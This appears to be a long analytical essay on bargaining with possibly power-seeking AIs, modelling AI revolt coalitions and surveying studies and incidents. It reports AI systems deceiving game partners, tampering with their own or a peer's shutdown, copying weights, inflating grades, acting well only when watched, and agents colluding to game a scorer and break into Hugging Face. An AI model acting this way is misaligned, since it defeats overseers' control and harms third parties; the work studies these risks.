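Salib and Goldstein also treat all AIs as one player. They argue that copies of the first highly capable AI would act as one if they shared goals and could coordinate, and that this AI might discourage investment in others. The first argument doesn't apply to copies that each want power for themselves. The second seems doubtful, since their own introduction mentions competing models that OpenAI and Anthropic released within two months of each other.

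When there are several AIs, contract and property rights work as a standing offer that an AI can accept without confessing anything or betraying anyone. But because the offer goes to every AI, making it means giving up a lot of power.

Consider again ten equally strong AIs planning a revolt that needs all of them and has a 60% chance of success. Together they expect 60 of the 100 units of power. If peace under the law gives them less than 60 units in total, they can find a division of the spoils that they all prefer to peace. If it gives them more, at least one will do better by staying out, whatever the division. Humans would then keep less than the 40 units they expect from a war. By contrast, humans could win over a single member by promising it only 12 units, even when it saw just a 50% chance that they would keep the promise.

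The result is better for humans if the AIs don't trust each other. Courts won't enforce an agreement to overthrow them, so the AIs would have to rely on trust. If each AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that its partners will share the spoils as agreed, the revolt is worth 30 units to all ten together, and giving them slightly more than 30 units of legal power is enough to prevent it. If any six AIs could win by themselves, each AI would need slightly more than 5 units, or about 50 in total. Humans would keep almost 50, which is still more than they expect from a war. Rights therefore help most while AIs can rely on human courts and have no equally good way to enforce agreements among themselves.

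AIs with property might also defend the law against an AI that attacked it. Suppose ten AIs own 4 units each and one of them attacks. Another AI can spend 1 unit helping humans, which lowers the attack's chance of success by 10 percentage points. This saves the helper only 0.4 units of its own property on average, so it would rather leave the defence to others. But its help is worth 3.6 units to the nine peaceful AIs together, including itself. Humans could solve this by taxing all the AIs to pay for defence, or by rewarding helpers with the attacker's property. An AI that owned 20 units would help without a reward, because it would save 2 units on average, but it would also be the most dangerous AI if it turned against humans.

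The same defence could become a force against humans. Goldstein describes how AIs might learn to act together, starting with strikes at the companies that employ them. They could pool money for research that makes all AIs more capable, then pay for AI police to protect them from criminal humans and rogue AIs. If the police grew strong enough to resist a small country, the AIs could tax one another by force and would have something like a government. Very large AI-run corporations could lead to the same result. Most of the early steps could be legal, and contracts would make them easier.

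Goldstein suggests making this kind of cooperation harder by building AIs with very different designs, or by giving each AI political and legal rights in an existing country so that it identifies with that country. The second idea would work better on an AI capable of loyalty than on one that wants only power.

How the gains from trade are divided among the AIs also matters if they ever become strong enough to ignore the law. In the earlier model without binding promises, AIs with powers 3, 4 and 5 expelled humans, who had power 10. If trade gives each AI 1 more unit, they have 4, 5 and 6 and still expel the humans. If all 3 units go to the strongest, the AIs have 3, 4 and 8. The two weaker ones then need protection from the strongest, so the ruling coalition consists of humans and the AIs with 3 and 8. In this case, equal growth is worse for humans than one AI pulling ahead, though it may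 look fairer and feel safer. But humans would lose their place in the coalition if the strongest AI grew until it could defeat everyone else together.

### Deals without new rights

Humans can make a deal with an AI that has none of these rights. The foundation that Stastny and colleagues propose for early schemers would work within present law, because its human trustees can sign contracts and go to court for the AI. An AI also doesn't need a new legal status if, as Pan thinks, it only has to act as though it can make deals.

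A foundation also lets humans choose which AIs to pay and what to pay them for, whereas a general right to own property would apply equally to an AI that had revealed a plot and one that was still hiding it.

The foundation can't make an AI independent of the company that owns it. Under present law, the company can forbid the AI to deal with anyone else and can delete it after the bargain. The trustees may also neglect the AI's interests, and the AI can't sue them. Salib and Goldstein want to remove that dependence because they think it makes an AI expect an attack.

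For most AIs, rights and individual deals could work together. An agent that wants only power is a harder case, because its independence also makes it dangerous. With unrestricted property rights, it could spend its first earnings on more computers, whereas a foundation could hold the AI's payment until humans were confident they could defend themselves.

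## Language models in games of alliance and betrayal

Whether humans could win over a member of an AI coalition depends partly on how well AIs bargain and how often they keep their word. Nobody has a power-only agent to test, but researchers have had existing language models play games in which players need allies and usually only one can win. They gave the models the goal of winning, so the results are evidence of how well models bargain, not of what they want.

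The best-known early system is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players negotiate in private before moving armies around a map of Europe. Cicero combined a small language model with planning algorithms and played about as well as people. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* that Cicero was still less persuasive than its human opponents. Since then, researchers have shown that ordinary language models can play whole games of this kind without special training.

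### A game with one winner

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, ten of which form four regions arranged in a square. Each player has a secret objective to hold a particular pair of diagonally opposite regions. The first to do so wins and the others get nothing. There are only two such pairs, so any two players want either the same regions or completely different ones. Players with different objectives make better allies, but players can lie about their objectives.

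On each turn, a player places new troops and can then attack its neighbours, start a private conversation with one opponent, and send an opponent up to two troops. The rules don't enforce promises. Players see only the territories they hold or border, and only actions that involve them, so they often can't check whether an ally attacked a third player as agreed.

On turn 3 of one game, the model playing Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted. It then allied with both Blue and Green. On turn 6 it betrayed Green by persuading Blue to attack. Blue then betrayed Yellow, but on turn 7 Yellow pretended to forgive it. By turn 14 the two were allies again, and Yellow was benefiting from Blue's support. On turn 17 Yellow betrayed Blue and won.

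The ending fits the model of ruling coalitions without binding promises, in which the stronger of two partners expels the weaker. But in that model, Blue would have foreseen the betrayal and refused to help. The game is also harsher than the model, because the players can't divide the prize, so the rules in effect make every player want supremacy. Three partners who hold one another in check could share power permanently in the model, but in the game each would eventually have to stop the other two from winning.

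### How often players kept their word

O'Neill and colleagues ran 1,136 games in total, with more than 16,000 private conversations, using six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Forty students and faculty members from their university also played 82 games, each with one human against three models. Models then played from the same 82 starting positions.

| | Humans | Models on average | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
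|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations involving deception | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

Humans did much better than the average model and about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model. They also bargained harder. Models reached a deal in 94% of their negotiations, while the paper gives the human rate as 73.5% in one place and 83.5% in another. Humans promised troops about once in every sixteen deals, and their opponents promised them more than five times as many troops as the humans promised in return.

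According to the paper's abstract, humans are significantly less reliable than models, but only the gap between humans and Gemini 3.1 Pro is clear. The gap between 65.4% and 70.2% could easily be chance. The abstract of *Cooperate to Compete* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 compares only the best human players with the best model.

These rates can serve as a rough measure of credibility. If an AI trusted each side according to its record in this game, it would value a promise of 10 units of power from Gemini 3.1 Pro at 7.8 units, and humans would have to promise 11.9 units to match that. The humans' disadvantage is small, and it may not carry over to serious offers, since the students lost nothing outside the game by breaking a promise.

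A player can mislead a partner without breaking a promise, as Yellow did when it hid its objective. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the average model but also deceived its opponents more often, according to another model that read its private reasoning.

It is also hard to tell how much a kept promise reflects trust, because the player may have wanted to do what it promised anyway. Kulkarni and colleagues predict which agreements Diplomacy players will honour by multiplying an agreement's value to a player by the player's estimate of how likely its partner is to keep it. In records of online games, this score tended to be high for agreements that players kept and low for those they broke. The calculation is much like the one for an AI weighing a human promise.

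### Deception against trusting partners

O'Neill and colleagues then changed the instructions for one player but not for its three opponents. Over 162 starting positions, a player with the usual instructions won 22.2% of games.

| Change to one player | Games won |
|---|---|
| It cannot negotiate | 12.3% |
| It keeps to a single partner | 16.7% |
| It demands more favourable deals | 30.9% |
| It asks for more troops | 30.9% |
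| It deceives when necessary | 32.7% |

A player without allies did badly. Keeping to a single partner also seemed to hurt performance, though that difference could be due to chance. The player with a single partner kept more of its agreements (77.0% against 70.6%) and deceived in only 7.4% of negotiations, which suggests that repeated dealings make partners more reliable.

The player told to deceive did so in 83% of its negotiations but still kept 62% of its agreements. Its opponents accepted almost every deal, but might have become more careful if deception had been common. Four such players playing each other could not each win a third of the games.

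O'Neill and colleagues did not measure whether players joined the weaker side or united against a leader. The rules make both less likely. Players often can't see who is ahead, and they get extra troops for eliminating an opponent, which gives them a reason to attack weaker players.

### Broken promises in Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence about leaders. It tested more than a dozen unmodified models in Diplomacy, the game Cicero played. In the main test, the model under study played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model.

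Players rated one another on a scale from enemy to ally. As a model gained territory, it usually began rating the others as enemies, and their ratings of it typically fell too. This fits the ruling-coalition model, in which players have reason to unite against one that is stronger than any two others combined. But a player can rate another as an enemy without attacking it, so the ratings don't show that weaker players actually joined forces.

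OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with the other players even when its army was large. It clearly outperformed Kimi K2, another strong model, when players could not exchange messages, but scored only slightly higher when they could, and that small difference could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its allies made it reluctant to take their territory. An agent that sought only power would not be reluctant for that reason, though it might fear losing an ally it still needed.

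The researchers also used GPT-4o to identify promises in eight games for each of four of the models and check them against the player's next orders. Each model broke between 35% and 51% of its promises overall, but the rate depended heavily on what it had promised.

| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay out of the way | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
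| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

A revolt would depend on promises to attack together, and these models usually broke such promises. If each of three AIs independently broke its promise 60% of the time, all three would attack in about 6% of cases. Humans mainly want AIs to hold back, and the models kept most of their promises to do so.

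Duffy and colleagues think the models understood which promises would limit them most, but some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and errors were especially common in orders to support another unit. An AI that failed to carry out a promised attack because it wrote an invalid order would be a poor ally, but better training could fix that.

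The researchers also tested whether a player could break up an alliance by talking. They set up a position in which all six other players regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using one method at a time. Lies worked 11% of the time. Lies and sincere apologies did much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but most players stayed hostile. Mistral Small ran all of these players, so other models might respond differently. Turkey also had no way to guarantee a payment, and the proposals for deals with AIs rely on guaranteed payment.

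Neither Diplomacy nor O'Neill and colleagues' game continues after someone wins. The games can therefore show a player betraying an ally to win, but not whether winners who had to keep sharing power would expel one another.

### More players, and a last round

Longer relationships matter in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which reports on 320 games played by four models. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. The figure was 81.3% with more players and 42.5% when players could communicate.

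When the models knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. This fits Salib and Goldstein's point that trade keeps the peace only if it has no known end. The result also suggests an AI that knows when its developers will replace it may be a dangerous partner as that date approaches.

The effect of extra players is evidence against the idea that having many AIs will keep the peace among them, though a war among AIs is different from a joint revolt against humans. The overall rates also average over large differences between models. Games with GPT-5 ended in war 96.3% of the time across all versions.

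### Missing a deal that everyone could trust

Players can fail to agree even when nobody can break a promise. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of one model represent three groups. One copy proposed a plan and all three voted on it. The plan was final if it passed, and otherwise each group got a fallback payoff.

When GPT-4.1 agents played games in which the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 plans passed under majority rule, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. The theory of minimum winning coalitions predicts this, since two members don't have to share anything with the third. When a plan needed all three votes, only 2 of 24 passed, and both benefited every group. The vote ended the game, so the winners had no chance to turn on each other.

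The failures under unanimity are more surprising. In one game with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group asked for a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60. The proposer, which represented the first group, instead offered one that would give them 77, 33 and 71. The second group voted no, so the proposer's group got only 41. Another plan would have given the proposer's group 57 and left both other groups better off than the fallback did.

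Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have picked one of them half the time. The models picked one in only 6 of 60 games, even though Ali reminded them that they needed all three votes. When he also showed them how many groups would gain from each plan, they picked one in 31 games.

The proposer chose badly even though neither of Fearon's two main causes of war was present, since it could see every payoff and the result was binding. AIs with this weakness might fail to agree on how to divide the gains of a revolt, but they might also miss a good deal with humans by demanding too much.

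### Choosing which group to join

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, study a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about which group it belongs to and not about what other groups do. Their agents form groups to answer questions that require mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 in each subject. A group's value is:

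v(S) = (average of the group's best score in each subject) − 0.15 × |S|<sup>1.3</sup>

Here |S| is the number of members, and the second term is the cost of coordinating them. The members divide the value equally.

An arrangement is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another group or work alone. In each round, the agents said whether they wanted to move, and one of them could do so. The researchers counted an arrangement as unstable if agents still wanted to move after 30 rounds.

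The experiment used two copies each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all models from 2024. With a plain prompt, 41.8% of attempts ended in a stable arrangement. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a prompt that led them through the skills, benefits and costs of each group raised it to 73.2%. With this last prompt, six agents all running Claude 3 Opus were stable 81.2% of the time, compared with 78.5% for GPT-4 and 62.3% for Llama 3. Stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

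Guo and colleagues attribute most of these differences to consistency. Agents gave the same answer to a repeated question 64% of the time with the plain prompt and 86% of the time with the longest prompt. In one unstable case, an agent kept joining and leaving the same group.

But "stable" here means only that the models didn't ask to move. Every agent would do best alone under the researchers' formula. For example, a GPT-4 agent with scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76 gets about 0.57 by itself. If it joins a Claude 3 Opus agent with scores of 0.62, 0.78 and 0.74, each gets about 0.19. The only truly stable arrangement is therefore six agents working alone, yet the groups averaged about two members. The experiment measured how consistently the models stated a preference, but not whether they found the best group.

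It also can't test the predictions of the ruling-coalition model. No group could defeat or expel anyone, there was no leader to unite against, and an agent could join a group without the group's consent. The stability check considered only agents that moved alone, so it would have missed two members who wanted to leave together. In the ruling-coalition model, this kind of joint action decides who rules.

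### How much depends on the instructions

O'Neill and colleagues told each model in its prompt that it was a strategic game-playing agent and that only one player could win. They also suggested forming alliances and named the command for starting a private conversation "collude". The models formed alliances under these instructions, which is weak evidence about whether they would do so unprompted.

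The wording of the prompt also changed the behaviour a great deal. One sentence encouraging deception raised the deception rate from 21% to 83%. In Diplomacy, 59% of Mistral Small's orders left a unit in place, and a more aggressive prompt reduced this to 24%. The same prompt raised another small model's wins from 3 games out of 10 to 9. An agent that consistently wanted power would presumably need less encouragement.

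The deception is still a reason for concern. O'Neill and colleagues point out that an apparently harmless game was enough to make models deceive and betray in ways they would refuse if asked directly. But the models may have treated lying as part of the game, just as people who would never cheat a friend bluff at poker.

Developers also train these models to be helpful, which conflicts with playing to win. This may be why the models accepted so many deals and gave away so many troops. An AI that really wanted power would probably be less generous to other AIs and to humans.

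## Language models that acted together without making a deal

The models in Diplomacy and the game based on Risk formed alliances because researchers had told them to win. In two cases from 2026, AI systems sided with one another although nobody had asked them to and they had not agreed on anything in return. In an experiment, models whose task would lead to another model's shutdown often protected that model. In a real incident, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately attacked another company together.

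### Protecting another model from shutdown

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models from six companies, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model got a routine office task that affected a second AI, its peer. In one scenario, the model graded 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail, and the peer would be shut down if it scored below a threshold. In a variant, the model could also edit the file that controlled the shutdown. In other scenarios, the model had to move or delete files on a server that was about to close, and following the instructions meant losing the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a neural network.

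A model could save its peer by inflating the peer's marks, disabling the shutdown, copying the peer's weights to another server, or behaving well only while it thought humans were watching. The researchers suggested none of these methods. They only let the model find a record of its past work with the peer, which gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. They also subtracted a baseline from the rate of false marking so that ordinary mistakes would not count as protection.

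All eight models protected the peer in some runs, even when the record described it as uncooperative. They did so more often when the peer was cooperative. The highest rate of protection was 99%.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) gives some rates by model from an earlier release of the study, which covered seven of the eight models. With a trusted peer, Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown in up to 95% of runs and copied the weights in up to 97%. These are its highest rates for any version of the task, so its averages were lower. GPT 5.2 inflated marks and tampered with the shutdown at moderate rates but never copied the weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

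Having a peer also made models protect themselves more. According to Dietrich, Gemini 3 Flash tampered with its own shutdown in 2.3% of runs when it was alone and in nearly 100% when a peer was present. In its private reasoning, it wrote that its shutdown would deprive the peer of a collaborator.

### Loyalty, aversion to harm, or an artefact

A blog post from Duke University (2026) reports two explanations from the researchers. Models may have absorbed human instincts about loyalty and survival from the human writing they learn from. They may also apply their safety training, which teaches them not to cause harm, too broadly and treat deleting a working AI as a harm. The second explanation fits Claude Haiku 4.5's objections well.

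A later replication with five of the models tested whether they protected only other AIs. In some runs, the replicators replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the marks were too low. The four models they tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI. Both of the explanations above predict this result, but a special loyalty to other AIs over humans does not.

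The behaviour could also be an artefact of the scenarios. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer. But a trust score stands out in a fictional office, and a model might treat its presence as a sign that it was meant to matter.

The replication gives some support to each side. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peer more often, but made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. Gemini 3 Flash's rates also differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team got different results too when it reran that model. The exact rates are therefore not very reliable, but the effect of the relationship reappeared in most scenarios. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 protected its peer, its reasoning mentioned that this conflicted with its instructions and gave a reason for doing it anyway.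 This suggests that the model had not misunderstood the task, though it may still have been playing along with a story.

None of these explanations involves a desire for power. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang arranges such behaviour in three stages: a model protects its own goals from retraining, then resorts to blackmail or spying when threatened with replacement, and finally protects other models. An agent that wanted only power would have reason to do the first two, but it would protect another AI only if it expected to need that AI.

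### What loyalty would add to the price of an informer

The marking task is close to asking a model to inform on another AI, because the model had to tell humans honestly that its peer was failing. Many models did not report this honestly, even though they owed the peer nothing. But the peer was only bad at its job, not plotting against anyone, and nobody offered the models a reward for honesty.

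If an AI cared about the other members of a coalition, humans would have to offer it more to inform on them. In the earlier example, the revolt needs all ten AIs and has a 60% chance of success, and an AI that saw a 50% chance that humans would keep their promise needed to be promised 12 units of power before it would inform. If it also values the survival of each of the other nine at 1 unit, and expects humans to shut them all down if the revolt fails or if it informs, a place in the revolt is worth 0.6 × (10 + 9) = 11.4 units to it. With the same 50% chance that humans keep their promise, they would have to promise about 23 units.

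Humans could reduce this by promising to spare the other nine. If the AI trusted that promise as much as the promise of payment, about 14 units would be enough. If it also cared about humans as much as the replication suggests, it would consider the harm a revolt would do to them, and might inform without payment.

### How 1,200 agents came to work together

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many began exchanging messages instead, and some went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

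*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the Redwood researcher who had earlier offered Claude 3 Opus a deal. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and private reasoning.

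About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI says that the research model was the main driver of the incident and that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

Many of the agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that they unintentionally included 30–40% of targets that cannot be broken into with the intended flaw. On July 8, an agent with one of these impossible tasks noticed that others were working in parallel and posted a request for help where they might see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

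The agents kept independently coming up with ways to communicate. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May. The company erased one message board on July 6, and by July 8 new agents had started two more. The agent that started the larger one didn't know about the other, which was five hours older. Copies of one model with similar problems apparently don't need to agree on a meeting place, because each is likely to think of the same one.

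Wijk and colleagues also noticed that agents could often understand messages that seemed too short to make sense. They suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar AIs doing similar work. This would help copies form a coalition and would make their messages harder for humans to read.

### Who did what

The agents with impossible tasks all wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. OpenAI didn't check how the agents had got their answers, and they could have passed with answers they already had. But they believed the scorer would check, and most of their joint work was an attempt to get around that.

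One agent soon became the main organiser. It had the same task as the board's founder but could run for much longer, so the founder handed over its notes. The organiser divided the work into several projects and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the organiser.

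The agents assigned an owner to each shared resource, and others could ask for a pause or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. These rules resemble the commitment devices in bargaining theory, but the agents used them to avoid interfering with each other. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. Another apparently trusted a signature without checking it.

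The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. When an agent found a way in on July 11, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined. They took on specialised roles, and new coordinators assigned the work. The investigators had an AI list the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
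| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In July, Fortune reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues agree that many were, but think most were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In the AI's analysis, this was the main motive of about 60 agents, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

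Two thirds of the agents also wanted equipment or login details, and some reasoned that making the group more capable would be useful in general. This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the agents sought power to pass a test. Nothing in the investigation suggests that they valued power for its own sake.

### The agents that stayed out

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not take part in the attack, but few of them seem to have decided against it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, so at most about 50 stayed out. Many of the other agents that did not take part may have finished before the attack or arrived after it.

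The investigators found one agent that refused outright because it considered the attack malicious. Another carried on but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher for access to a dataset. One of the agents leading the attack vetoed this because it considered the email manipulative, and the third agent obeyed.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack, though a lone agent could have used only the first excuse.

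### Why cooperation was cheap

The agents' goals were compatible, unlike those of agents that seek only power. If one agent passed its test, the others could still pass theirs, and a trick that one discovered would work for all of them. They had no prize to divide and nobody to expel, so they didn't need to bargain. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades, such as an offer to watch over another agent's files in return for the same.

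In several projects, some agents ran experiments on themselves that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the others information. The organiser appointed recruiters to find agents that had little time left. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had already spoiled its own chances and could save hundreds of others.

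Such a sacrifice requires very little altruism. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and running its experiment would eliminate that chance but raise the chances of 1,000 other agents by one percentage point each. The agent would give up 0.05 expected passes, and the others would gain 10 in total. It should run the experiment if it cares about another agent's success more than 0.5% as much as its own. An agent that cared only about itself would refuse, and so would a power-only agent.

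The agents were not perfectly united either. The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments abandoned its attempt minutes before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. But the investigators did not notice any agents free-riding on the shared work.

The source of the agents' willingness to help is unclear. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some cases, so the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Most of the agents were also copies of the same model, which may have given them the same habits. About one in twenty was a copy of a different model, so agents did not have to be copies of the same model to cooperate, though both models came from OpenAI.

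Copies that cooperate this readily may bargain as one faction, but this incident doesn't show what they would do if each wanted power only for itself and they had to divide what they gained.

### Whether one of them would have informed

No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the records found only three to six that considered it. They gave mostly practical reasons for not doing it, either that reporting wasn't their task or that they saw no way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

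This is weak evidence that the agents would have turned down an offer, because nobody made them one. They wanted to pass a test, and a pass is much easier to grant than a share of the future. OpenAI could have promised full marks to any agent that showed its task was impossible or reported a way to cheat. That would have given many of them what they wanted, and they could have accepted without having to trust the company for years.

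Even a small willingness to report might have been enough to produce at least one report. Suppose each of the 700 attackers had a 0.3% chance of using an easy reporting channel, roughly the share of the records in which an agent considered alerting someone. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would report is 1 − 0.997<sup>700</sup>, or about 88%. If they were so alike that they all made the same choice, it would be only 0.3%. The lone refusal and the few agents that thought of alerting humans suggest that copies do not always choose alike, but the 90% that joined suggest that their choices are far from independent.

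Someone would also have had to act on the report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A message from one agent might have been clearer than those signs, but OpenAI might have failed to act on it too.

Humans may also have to rely on AIs to tell them what other AIs have done. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. One copy described an agent submitting malicious code under a harmless label but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because the other agents on the board had approved it. The investigators saw no outright lies but could not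 rule them out. They also worry that the analysis made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. An AI may give a misleading account of other agents simply because it accepts their view of what they were doing, even if it has no loyalty to them.
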